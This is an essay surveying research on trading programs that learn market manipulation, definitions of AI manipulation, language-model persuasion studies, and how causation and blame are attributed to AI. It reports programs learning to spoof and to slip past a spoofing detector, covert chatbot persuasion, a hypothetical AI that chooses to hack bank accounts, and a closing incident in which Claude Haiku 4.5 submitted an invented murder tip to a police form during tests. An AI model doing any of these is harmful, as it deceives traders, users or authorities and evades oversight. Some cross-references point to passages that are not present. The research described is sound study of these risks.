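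Trading firms often backtest a program, which means calculating what it would have earned at past prices. Those prices don't respond to the program's orders, so the program can't learn from backtesting how its orders move the market. Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, compared backtesting with training in a simulated market whose prices do respond.

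The market had one stock with a fair value of 10,000 and 900 ordinary traders, whose orders depended on the fair value, the recent trend and random noise. The program was a list of 800 instructions, each to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. Mizuta started with 10,000 random lists, ran each of them in the market, kept the 400 most profitable and filled the other places with random variations and splices of successful lists. Mizuta repeated this for 1,500 generations, which took 15 million market runs.

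The winning list bought heavily at the start and pushed the price up. The program then bought little while trend-following traders kept the price rising, and sold its shares at the higher price. Mizuta calls this market manipulation, although nobody had programmed the strategy. When Mizuta repeated the search with prices that the program's trades could not change, as in backtesting, the winning list mostly bought while the stock was below its fair value.

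The winning list would contain the same trades even if every other trader left the market. The search that selected it responded to the effect of the trades, but only because that effect changed the profits. The way people select a program can therefore introduce an aim, even if the finished program represents nothing about the market.

Mizuta ran the search only once and tested every list against the same traders with the same random numbers. One run is enough to show that such a search can discover manipulation, which was the purpose, but not how often it would. The winning list may also have exploited chance events in that session. Manipulation was probably easy, too, because the traders could give recent trends a weight of up to 100 but the fair value a weight of at most 1.

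### Learning to spoof

*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) used Q-learning, so this program could respond to circumstances instead of following a fixed list. Spoofing is placing orders one means to cancel, to make other traders see demand or supply that isn't there. The simulated market contained 500 traders that bid at random around private values, 500 that compared the price with their own estimates, and ten fast traders that predicted price movements from the orders on display and so were the ones a spoofer could fool.

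Byrd rewarded the program for its trading profit, minus a small charge for each request to the exchange. The program received a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it held shares and whether selling them now would meet its profit target. Byrd trained a separate neural network to detect spoofing, using orders from a program written to spoof. The detector rated sequences of 20 orders and cancellations from 0 to 1.

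| Version of the program | Average daily profit | Detector's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Can only buy at once, sell or wait | $405 | 0.000 |
| Can also place and cancel lower bids | $61,764 | 0.755 |
| Same, with lower rewards for suspected spoofing | $19,987 | 0.072 |
| Same, with suspect actions less likely | $21,871 | 0.043 |

Once the program could place and cancel bids, it learned to spoof. Its profits came mainly from the fast traders and ranged from about $24,000 to $121,000 a day, depending on the size of its bids. Q-learning can produce this behavior without representing deceit. When a program that holds shares displays bids, the fast traders push the price up, and the price more often reaches a level where selling would meet the target. The program's table then gives a higher value to displaying bids while it holds shares. If the price were certain to rise anyway, the bids would only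 cost fees, and a program that has learned this well would not place them. By the test of Ward and colleagues, such a program therefore intends the rise.

Byrd had first checked that a hand-written spoofing program could make money with the same facts and actions. The experiment therefore shows that a profit objective can lead a program to choose spoofing when the available actions include it, but not that a program would invent spoofing from scratch. The most restricted version could not place lower bids, so some of the difference in profit may come from legitimate uses of such bids.

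The two guided versions are encouraging, but the fast traders still lost nearly fifty times as much to them as they did in the market with the restricted program. The guided programs may have earned that money legitimately, or through a kind of spoofing that the detector misses. Byrd acknowledges that guidance can inhibit only what the detector recognises.

### Losing on trades to gain elsewhere

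A trader may also want to move a price because of what it owns outside the market. Many contracts pay out according to a benchmark, a reference value calculated from recent trades. If a program buys 100 shares for $1 more than each is worth, it loses $100. But if its contracts gain $10 for every cent the benchmark rises, and the purchases raise the benchmark by 20 cents, the contracts gain $200.

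*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) describes a simulated market in which one trader had holdings tied to the benchmark and the many others did not. Shearer and Rauterberg tested manipulative strategies learned through deep reinforcement learning and much simpler ones of the same family as the random bidder. The manipulator did worse in the market itself but gained much more from its holdings. Trading created less value overall, but once the manipulator's outside gains were included, the traders as a group were still better off. The losses fell on whoever held the other side of the benchmark contracts.

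This result is less surprising than Byrd's, because the manipulator's payoff included the benchmark from the start. The simpler strategies also show that a manipulator doesn't have to learn, since a designer can build the manipulation in.

### What simulated markets leave out

The fast traders in Byrd's market kept reading the order book the same way no matter how much they lost. A real trading firm would presumably change its method or stop trading, which would make spoofing less profitable. Mizuta's program and Byrd's unguided program also faced no surveillance or fines.

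The results also depend on how strongly prices respond to orders. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in simulations that spoofing earned much less, and did less harm to other traders, in markets with high liquidity, where people can trade easily without moving the price. Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TradeGauntlet*, used one day of Nasdaq data from 2012 to measure the link between displayed orders and price movements one second later. Relative to the gap between the best buying and selling prices, the link was more than ten times as strong for Intel and Microsoft as for Apple, Amazon and Google. These are correlations, so we can't infer from them how far a false order would have moved any of the prices. But real markets evidently respond enough to tempt people to spoof, since Byrd cites a study that found widespread spoofing in Korean stock exchange data.

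Language-model agents have so far behaved differently in a comparable test. Nandi and colleagues gave Anthropic's models Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordinary tasks in a simulated market, either to buy a set quantity cheaply or to offer both buying and selling prices. In 1,680 sessions, none of the alerts were for spoofing, and all were for a model accidentally trading with itself. This doesn't contradict Byrd's result, because the models decided only once a minute for twelve minutes and weren't trained on the resulting profits. A closer comparison would be a language model trained further on its own trading profits, in a market that reacted to its orders.

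## Can a system manipulate people without meaning to?

Spoofing misleads other traders, so it is natural to call it manipulation even when a program learned it from its own profits. It is harder to say whether a system can manipulate the people who use it. Most philosophers who study manipulation think that the manipulator must intend to get someone to do something, while showing too little concern for that person as an agent. If they are right, a system that intends nothing can't manipulate anyone, however much it changes what people watch, buy or believe. Anyone who thinks it can needs a different definition. The definition matters in practice because the EU bans some manipulative AI systems.

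### An engineer who only wanted to interest people

*Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a Cardiff University blog post by the philosophers Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson, describes a hypothetical engineer at Instagram who builds a program to recommend videos and advertisements that will interest users. The program measures interest by how long people watch and how often they click. After some training, it produces results the engineer did not expect. It shows Americans of all political views far-right videos that call for insurrection, along with advertisements for guns. Some viewers like the videos and others find them repulsive but gripping, so both groups keep watching and clicking.

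One response, which fits the standard theory of action, is that calling a program manipulative is just a loose way of talking about the people behind it. But the engineer only wanted to interest people, so this response implies that nobody manipulated the viewers, including those who bought a gun because the videos had frightened them.

We could instead define manipulation as any influence that bypasses a person's rational decision-making, whether or not anyone intends it. That definition would include the recommender, but it is far too broad. Pepp and her co-authors describe Daniel, who has been sober for three months and has left a partner he used to drink with. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like his ex-partner, and he suddenly longs to get drunk. The stranger didn't manipulate Daniel, even though seeing that face bypassed his reasoning.

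The four philosophers therefore add a condition to the concept. Behaviour is manipulative if it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and if this tendency is part of why the behaviour exists. The recommender shows propaganda partly because propaganda keeps people watching longer than they would rationally choose, whereas the stranger's looks are not explained by their effect on Daniel.

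The reformed definition makes manipulation depend on a program's history. Suppose an app shows the newest posts first because that was easiest to program, and this happens to make people check it compulsively. By this definition, the app isn't manipulating them. The company then tries other orders and keeps "newest first" because it brings in the most visits. The same code is now manipulative, even if nobody at the company knows why people visit so often. The distinction is useful because, in the second case, compulsive checking helps explain why users still see the newest posts first. If someone removed that order, the company's testing would probably lead it to another design with the same effect.

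### Influence that ignores reasons

Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, also defines manipulation without requiring intention. His "indifference view," set out in *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk 2024), counts influence as manipulative when it aims at a particular goal by means that no person or process selected for revealing reasons to the target. The aim can be a function rather than anyone's intention. A website that makes it hard to cancel a subscription has the function of locking subscribers in, whether or not any designer wanted that. YouTube's "watch next" feature has the function of keeping people watching, and it will offer an extremist video whether or not the video gives the viewer any reason to watch it.

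On this view, even good arguments can be manipulative. Klenk takes an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a politician offers voters rational arguments only because she thinks they are the best way to win. She would switch to slogans if slogans worked better, so Klenk counts her as a manipulator. She probably isn't one by the definition Pepp and her co-authors propose, because rational arguments don't bypass anyone's reasoning.

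If the Instagram program finds that one user will watch guitar lessons for hours, she may learn to play and be glad she found them. But the program chose the lessons to keep her watching, just as it chose propaganda for others, so the indifference view implies that it manipulated her too, which is hard to accept. Klenk admits that the view must avoid classing too many AI systems as manipulative, and suggests comparing the means a system chose with the means someone would have chosen to reveal reasons. For the guitar lessons, the two might well be the same. Indifference seems better as a warning sign of manipulation than as a definition of it, because a program that ignores reasons will drop the lessons as soon as something worse holds her attention for longer.

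Klenk (2022) takes another approach in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, which separates manipulated behaviour from manipulative behaviour. On this account, someone's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the relevant sense. Since technology can make injustice possible, the viewers might be victims of manipulation even if there is no manipulator. This avoids the question of what the program intends, but people would then have to agree on which influences are unjust.

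### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Many writers on digital technology say that manipulation is always hidden. Klenk explains in *(Online) Manipulation* why this view is attractive. If people see an influence for what it is and go along with it willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong with the influence. If they go along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. Defining manipulation as hidden seems to leave room for it between these two cases.

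But some manipulation is open, and the victim knows what is going on. In an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father thinks New York is too dangerous for his daughter to visit. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In another of Gorin's examples, an employee competes for promotion with a recovering alcoholic and openly tries to get her drinking again.

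These examples are convincing, and they matter for recommenders because many people know an app picks videos to keep them watching, but they watch anyway. Disclosure may do little in other settings too. City News Service's *AI Shopping Assistants That May Have Their Own Agendas* reports a Princeton experiment in which 2,012 people each chose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked one title in five as sponsored. When a language model tried to persuade people to take the sponsored books, 61% did, nearly three times as many as otherwise. Adding a "sponsored" label lowered the figure only to 55.5%.

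### What people would endorse

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) defines manipulation and deception by a statement's effect on the person it addresses, regardless of how the system works or what its makers intended. A statement is manipulative if it tends to move her choice further from the one she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, and deceptive if it tends to move her beliefs further from those she would endorse under the same conditions. Conditions are semi-ideal when she has received all the relevant public information and has had enough time to think about it.

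Suppose a voter thinks it 40% likely that a policy reduced crime, and would say 60% after going through the evidence. A chatbot that talks her down to 30% deceives her. One that talks her up to 70% doesn't, because she is now 10 points from her considered view instead of 20. One that talks her up to 90% does deceive her, even though it moves her in the right direction, because she ends up 30 points away. It makes no difference whether each of the chatbot's statements is true. A news channel can mislead people by showing them nothing but true stories about crimes by members of one group.

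Semi-ideal conditions don't require a person to reason well. Tarsney sets the standard this low so that researchers can roughly reproduce the conditions, and so that nobody else has to decide what is rational or good for that person. A chatbot that exaggerates the benefits of exercise to help people would still deceive them, because they would reject the exaggeration after seeing the evidence.

Tarsney's definitions cover only language, so applying them to the recommender means treating showing a video as a kind of statement. The program can then treat two viewers alike but manipulate only one of them. It has manipulated a viewer who is appalled by the propaganda and would, on reflection, rather have spent the evening differently, but not a sympathiser who would still choose the videos after studying the evidence.

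Tarsney's definition is too broad as an account of what "deception" ordinarily means, since it implies that a stranger who sincerely gives you wrong directions is deceiving you. But Tarsney wants a stricter standard for AI than for people, and the breadth is less of a problem for that purpose, because a person misled by a chatbot is no better off if the chatbot meant well. To apply the standard, evaluators would have to compare the choices people make before using a system, after using it, and under something like semi-ideal conditions. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours for a single model, and proposes training other AI systems to do much of the checking.

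### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts possible definitions of manipulation along four axes and describes the difficulties with each.

A system has an *incentive* to change people if doing so increases its reward in training. Whether it does can depend on the period over which the reward is measured. Suppose a documentary holds a viewer for four minutes a day. A conspiracy video holds her for three minutes on the first day, but gets her interested enough to watch for five minutes on each later day. A program that maximises today's viewing will show her the documentary, but one that maximises the week's viewing will show her the conspiracy video, because 3 + 6 × 5 = 33 minutes is more than 7 × 4 = 28. In 2023 several platforms seemed to be considering a switch to long-term measures, and one of the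 original reasons was to reduce clickbait. Carroll and colleagues point out that the switch could encourage slower kinds of manipulation that are harder to notice.

A system has *intent*, in their sense, if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, though this doesn't mean that it has a mind. This axis separates systematic manipulation from accidents, such as a program showing a harmful video once while trying out different videos. Researchers have proposed formal tests for intention, but they don't agree on which to use. If the Instagram program only estimates how long each video will hold a viewer and shows the one with the highest estimate, it has no plan to change anybody.

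*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires covertness. In their view, influence that someone knows about is persuasion if she agrees to it and coercion if she doesn't. The guilt trip is evidence against this view, because the daughter knew what her father was doing and didn't welcome it, but was still free to go to New York.

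*Harm* depends on what the recommender is compared with, which might be a random selection of videos, the newest videos first, a competitor's app or no app at all. Viewers' opinions would also have changed somewhat without the recommender. Even if researchers could measure all these changes, people would disagree about which were harmful.

The definitions lead to different conclusions when we change the recommender slightly. In the table, we assume that the propaganda harms its viewers and that they don't know how the program works unless the company has told them.

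| The recommender… | Manipulation requires intention | It bypasses reasoning and exists partly because it does | It is indifferent to reasons | It leads people away from what they would endorse | It needs incentive, intent, covertness and harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| learns that propaganda holds viewers who would rather stop | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it plans |
| shows them the same propaganda by random choice | No | No | No | Yes | No |
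| learns that guitar lessons hold a viewer who is glad of them | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| learns to show propaganda, and the company explains this to viewers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The three definitions that require neither intention nor planning give the same answer for the engineer's original program. They give different answers for the random one because they serve different purposes, such as helping the viewers or preventing a repetition, neither of which requires finding an intention first. Someone who wants to help the viewers will care that the videos led them astray, however the program picked them. The difference between chance and learning matters for preventing a repetition, since a program that has learned what holds people's attention will keep using it.

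There is some evidence that real recommenders have behaved like the engineer's program. Carroll and colleagues cite studies in which changes to recommendation algorithms affected users' moods, beliefs and preferences. Platforms have also had to push angry posts and clickbait down their rankings, which suggests their programs had been promoting them without anyone wanting it. Publishers and users may have caused part of the problem, though, by producing and sharing what gets attention. Outsiders can seldom tell how much the programs contributed, because the programs are secret and the companies have little to gain from publishing proof that they manipulate people.

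### Slanted assistants

Chatbots and writing assistants are easier to study, because researchers can set up their own. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant the researchers had configured to argue for one side. Its suggestions influenced both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

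*ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, an article on the Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel, describes a similar experiment that Anthropic has since run with experts. Fifty professional analysts used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to evaluate an advice scheme at a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make four decisions about method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions to argue convincingly, not to distort the data, and to give way if the evidence pointed the other way.

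The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Without the agent's influence, the coin would have made them agree about half the time. Analysts who already had a view switched in 60% of cases when the agent opposed it, compared with 6% when the agent agreed. Of all participants, 77% used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes word for word, but only 15% said outright that the arguments came from the agent. About half thought the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's, but the agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced the others.

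Nobody at Anthropic intended to steer the analysts toward a particular measure of productivity. But the researchers did want the agent to argue for whichever side was chosen by coin flip, and they deliberately made its preferences stronger than usual. The experiment shows how easily experts adopt an assistant's preference, but not how strong such preferences are in ordinary use.

### How far a conversation moves people

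*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) is the largest comparison of AI and human persuaders so far. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a language model for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political instead.

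The AI systems moved their partners by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people and 8.3 for elite competitive debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. Debaters who returned after eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI, reached 9.7. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7.

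The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote almost 300 words per reply with hardly any delay, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 50. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims participants heard was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

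That makes it hard to say whether the AI persuaded people or manipulated them. According to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, persuasion gives people reasons that they can inspect and reject, while manipulation deceives them. The AI gave plenty of reasons, but a person who receives 37 claims in 15 minutes can't inspect many of them. By the indifference view, the AI was manipulating people, because the researchers had told it to supply information on the grounds that this works best. By Tarsney's definition, the answer depends on whether the claims were accurate, since accurate ones may well have brought people closer to what they would think after studying the question.

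Most of the effect wore off. Five to ten months later, the AI's influence on people's views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not detectable. After four and a half months, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

In two survey experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le found that language models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026). Of the seven models they tested, Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

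Outside such experiments, people rarely sit down to let a chatbot change their minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, therefore gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use over eight weeks. They assigned people at random to one of three groups:

- one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up;
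- another group had an ordinary chatbot;
- the last group had an ordinary chatbot and then a single, openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a political debate. Users may seldom have mentioned the policy, so the result doesn't show that covert arguments are weak in themselves, but it does show that an influence can lose most of its reach when it is hidden. A definition of manipulation that covers only hidden influence would include the covert chatbot, which hardly changed anyone's mind, and exclude the open one, which had a much larger effect.

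Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more generally that the large effects in these studies haven't carried over to the real world, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can use the same models. That is a good reason to doubt that the models are already deciding elections, but weaker evidence against small effects, which would be hard to detect without a comparison group.

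In all these persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI to persuade, so humans intended the effect, just as a campaign does when it hires a canvasser. The figures show how much influence such a system can have, but not whether it would influence people in a consistent direction if nobody wanted it to.

### Slants that nobody chose

To find that out, researchers have to leave the system as it is. CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a preliminary report from a Princeton research centre, did this in the last days before the 2026 midterm elections. In five American states, 160 people asked their own ChatGPT accounts the same questions about the election, twice with the memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. Two other language models, without being told which answers were personalised, rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to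 +3 (favouring the Republicans).

ChatGPT's answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations when memory was on. The shift seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since ChatGPT told people how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The participants hadn't asked for a slant, the researchers hadn't told ChatGPT to produce one, and, as far as the study shows, nobody at OpenAI wanted one.

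Whether this slant counts as manipulation under the reformed definition depends on what caused it. If training favoured answers that flatter people's politics because users rate them highly, the slant exists partly because of its effect on users, and it could be manipulative. If ChatGPT only remembers that someone cares about farm subsidies and therefore says more about them, the slant is closer to ordinary helpfulness. We can't tell from the ratings of the answers which explanation is right. The study also didn't measure whether the answers changed anyone's opinion.

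*What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) measured what people did after talking to an AI assistant about their finances. Gorodnichenko and Heil surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026 and randomly assigned them to receive information about past inflation, talk to the assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and their own spending and saving, do both, or do neither. People mostly asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally advised them to cut back. The conversations changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their understanding of economic concepts largely unchanged.

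Gorodnichenko and Heil report the advice to cut back as something they observed, which suggests that it came from the model and the questions people asked. If so, the advice consistently influences behaviour in a direction nobody chose. It probably isn't manipulation, since many people who worry about their budgets would endorse spending less after thinking it over. But advice that suits each household can still have an effect that none of them wants. If millions of people ask the same few models and all cut back at once, shops will sell less and some of those people may lose their jobs.

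The political slant would probably move most people's opinions by less than a point, since it is a slight difference in emphasis, and Velez and colleagues' chatbot moved opinion by about one point after deliberately arguing for eight weeks. The slant also pulls Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, so its effects would largely cancel out in the vote count but leave the parties' supporters a little further apart.

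## When can an outcome be attributed to the system?

If a chatbot's slant moves public opinion by half a point, some people have changed their minds because of it, but nobody can say which people. The donation experiment had the same limit because it measured an average. A particular donor who gave 50 pence might have given as much without talking to the AI. So we can't tell from a system's average influence whether it caused a particular outcome. Even when we know that it did, we still have to decide separately who should answer for that outcome.

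### Three signals to sell

Lawyers usually begin with the but-for test, which treats something as a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Both booksellers' programs meet this test, because removing either would have stopped the price from climbing.

The but-for test fails when several causes are each enough to produce the outcome. Suppose an investment fund runs three trading programs and sells its shares in a company if any one of them signals "sell". One morning all three do. Whichever signal had been missing, the other two would still have triggered the sale, so the test implies that none of the three caused it. That can't be right, because nothing else triggered the sale.

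The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of "actual cause" that avoids this result. They describe a situation by variables and by equations that state how the variables depend on one another. Here A, B and C are 1 if the program in question signals and 0 if it doesn't, and S is 1 if the fund sells:

> S = 1 if A = 1 or B = 1 or C = 1; otherwise S = 0

Simplified a little, an event caused an outcome if

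- both of them happened;
- we can set some of the other variables, perhaps to values they did not really have, so that the outcome happens with the event and doesn't happen without it;
- no part of the event is superfluous.

For the first program, we set B and C to 0. The fund then sells if A is 1 and doesn't sell if A is 0, so the first program's signal was a cause of the sale. By the same reasoning, the other two programs' signals were also causes.

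Halpern and Pearl limit which settings we may use, because otherwise too many things would count as causes. Suppose the third program stays silent, the first program's signal arrives a second before the second program's, and the fund's broker acts only on the earlier one. The but-for test again finds no cause, since either signal would have led to the sale without the other. In the formal model, we add a variable for whether the broker acts on the later signal, which he did not. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the earlier signal, there is no sale, so the earlier signal was a cause. The later one wasn't. We could make the sale depend on it only by having the broker act on it, and the definition rules this out because he never did. (Halpern later revised the definition so that we may hold other variables only at their actual values. In that version, three simultaneous signals are jointly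 the cause of the sale, and each is part of it.)

In 2004 Hana Chockler and Halpern added a measure that they called the degree of responsibility:

> degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other variables we have to change before the outcome depends on the event. When all three programs signal at once, k is 2 for each of them, so each signal has a degree of 1/3. If only one had signalled, its signal would have a degree of 1. In an election that ends 11 to 0, five voters would have to switch sides before any one of the remaining votes decided the result, so each vote has a degree of 1/6.

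Suppose the three programs come from different companies, but all send their data to one shared model and pass on its output. If the model had not returned "sell", none of the programs would have signalled, so k is 0 and the model's output has a degree of 1. Each program's signal still has a degree of 1/3. Someone who sees only the signals can't tell whether the programs produced them independently or got them all from one model. To attribute the sale correctly, an investigator has to find out where the signals came from.

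None of these calculations depends on an intention, or even a goal. The degrees would be the same if each program had tossed a coin. Someone who believes that only beings with intentions can act can still accept that the model has a degree of 1, because a rock that blocks a pipe can also have a degree of 1.

A degree of responsibility of 1 doesn't make the model the only cause. The fund manager's decision to connect the programs to the broker also has a degree of 1, because there would have been no sale without it. The same is true of the electricity supply. Degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1, because they are not shares of a whole. If pricing software raised margins in a German town with two filling stations, and did so only because both had adopted it, each owner's decision has a degree of 1, not one half. Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock proposed ranking causes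 by how far they depart from what is normal, to explain why we would still name the software and not the electricity. Their sense of "normal" includes what people ought to do, so the ranking doesn't depend on causation alone.

Chockler and Halpern also defined a degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility, given what someone believed before acting. Suppose the trader who switches on the first program thinks it equally likely that only that program will signal and that all three will. The degree of blame is then ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓ = ⅔. Blame in this sense requires beliefs, but not an intention to cause the outcome. The random bidder has no beliefs, so a degree of blame can't be calculated for it, though one can be calculated for its owner.

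### The responsibility gap

Ordinary blame usually requires that a person had some control over what happened and could have known about it. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines undermine both conditions. We hold a machine's operator responsible because she decides what it does, and its manufacturer responsible if it fails to work as described. But a learning machine changes its own rules while in use, so neither of them can fully predict or control what it will do. He argued that blaming them would therefore be unfair and that the machine can't properly be blamed either, and he called the result a responsibility gap. The filling station's price-setter fits this description quite well, since neither its programmer nor its owner chose the pattern it learned.

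The main reply is that somebody chose to deploy the system. A man who lets an aggressive dog off its lead in a park can foresee that it may chase someone, even if he can't tell whom. In the same way, a company that releases a learning program knows that it will do things nobody predicted. The company can test the program, restrict it, monitor it or decide not to release it. On this view, unpredictability is a reason for more care, not an excuse.

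I find no good answer to this

 reply where the harm is of a kind that a careful company would expect. It is weaker in two other situations. A company may have taken every reasonable precaution, in which case we can still ask it to explain, repair and pay, but it would be harsh to blame it. Or the harm may need several deployments, each harmless alone. A station owner who installs pricing software may not know that the rival across the road is about to do the same. Each owner answers for one decision, and neither decision need have been wrong. In such cases there may be a gap in blame, although there are still people who can be asked to put things right.

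The gap can also serve as an excuse. Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* describes how, in 2020, Stanford Medical Center gave only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians a place in the first round of Covid vaccinations, while including some administrators and remote workers. The leadership apologised and blamed "very complex algorithms". But people had decided to use the algorithm, and they could have checked who was on its list.

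### Whom people blame

Legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, so it matters how people without legal training judge these cases. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told British and American participants about Henry Brown, who asks a powerful AI system to "generate money quickly". The system decides on its own to hack hundreds of bank accounts. Fifty participants rated how much each had caused the losses on a scale from 0 to 100, giving the AI an average of 80 and Brown 42. By Chockler and Halpern's measure, the two are equally responsible, each with a degree of 1, because the losses required both the request and the hacking.

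Carro and Lagnado then varied who gave the instruction, who carried it out, and who thought of hacking. The table shows the average blame ratings.

| Story | Blame for the one who instructs | Blame for the one who hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 |
| Human tells AI to make money, and AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI tells human to hack the bank | 57 | 87 |
| AI tells human to make money, and human chooses hacking | 25 | 94 |

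In the first story, participants thought the losses would have been about equally unlikely without Brown or without the AI, but they blamed Brown nearly twice as much. Their blame depended more on who chose hacking than on the but-for test. When the AI made that choice, most of the blame shifted to it. In a further version, the AI also chose its own goal, deciding that money would bring it influence, but this made no significant difference. These participants seem to have cared much more about who chose the means than about the ownership of goals, which Popa and others treat as central to agency.

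Participants also judged humans more harshly than AIs for the same act. A human who chose to hack received a blame rating of 94, compared with 74 for an AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as freer than an AI to refuse an instruction.

Another experiment added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the company released the system to beat its competitors even though its tests had shown that the system could attack banks. In the other, it skipped the tests. In both versions, participants rated the company as a major cause, about equal to Brown when he had ordered the hacking and to the AI when he hadn't. Adding the company hardly changed the AI's ratings but lowered Brown's, even when he had left the system unsupervised.

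Carro and Lagnado say that this runs counter to the responsibility gap, because people still held a distant human actor causally responsible. It does show that people still see the developer as a cause when the AI is autonomous. But both of these developers had been careless, and the gap is most plausible when the developer hasn't been. Moreover, Matthias was asking whom it is fair to hold responsible, which a survey can't settle.

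The last experiment described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When Brown had asked only for money, his rating as a cause fell from 51 to 25 and his blame rating from 50 to 28, even though his request was just as necessary as before. This result is more worrying because, if jurors reason the same way, describing the software in more detail could reduce the blame they assign to a defendant.

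In four other experiments from 2026, 1,801 participants judged lending decisions that a person made with either an AI or another human. The errors ranged from discriminatory rejections to harmless filing mistakes. Participants held the person more responsible when the partner was an AI, by an average of 10 points out of 100. They did so even when the person in the story was themselves and blaming the AI would have been convenient. The explanation that best fit the data was that people see an AI as carrying out tasks within constraints, and therefore see the human as the one with discretion.

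This agrees with Carro and Lagnado's first story, in which Brown orders the hacking and gets most of the blame. It may also explain why their second story has a different result, because an AI that chooses to rob a bank is hardly a constrained implementer. A loan officer who reviews an AI's recommendations still has discretion. A bank that lets an agent reject applicants without review is closer to Brown, and people might then blame the officer less and the system more.

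How perceiving a mind in an AI affects blame is less settled. Joo asked 180 people about five incidents based on real events, including photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas, and had them divide 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Each additional point of perceived mind, on a seven-point scale, was associated with about 4 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and 3 fewer for the company. Because the total was fixed, any increase in the AI's share had to reduce someone else's. The result was also only a correlation, so Joo ran experiments that described the AI to some participants in more human terms, in one case as a tall 30-year-old man who likes hiking and has a dog. These experiments supported the conclusion that perceiving a mind in an AI makes people blame it more.

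In the lending experiments, by contrast, perceived mind did not explain the results. Both findings can be right, because the lending experiments asked why a person gets more responsibility beside an AI than beside a colleague, while Joo asked why people blame some AI systems more than others. The findings conflict more on whether the people behind a system escape blame. Joo's first study suggests that a company is blamed less if its product seems to have a mind, whereas participants in Carro and Lagnado's study gave developers high ratings when the AI was very autonomous. Part of the difference may come from the scales, since Carro and Lagnado let participants give everyone a high score. Joo also collected the data in early 2022, before ChatGPT, and people may now credit a fluent chatbot with a mind without being told that it has a dog.

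### A false tip in Philadelphia

Late on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out, as part of an automated test. One page, from the Philadelphia police, asked for information about an unsolved murder, and the model filled in the form. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model wrote that it had seen someone matching the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. It also asked the police to contact it but left the contact fields blank. A filter marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the investigators.

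The model's submission clearly caused the false tip, because there would have been no tip without it. As far as the police know, the tip did not influence the investigation. In the petrol market, drivers paid real money, but the cause is hard to establish.

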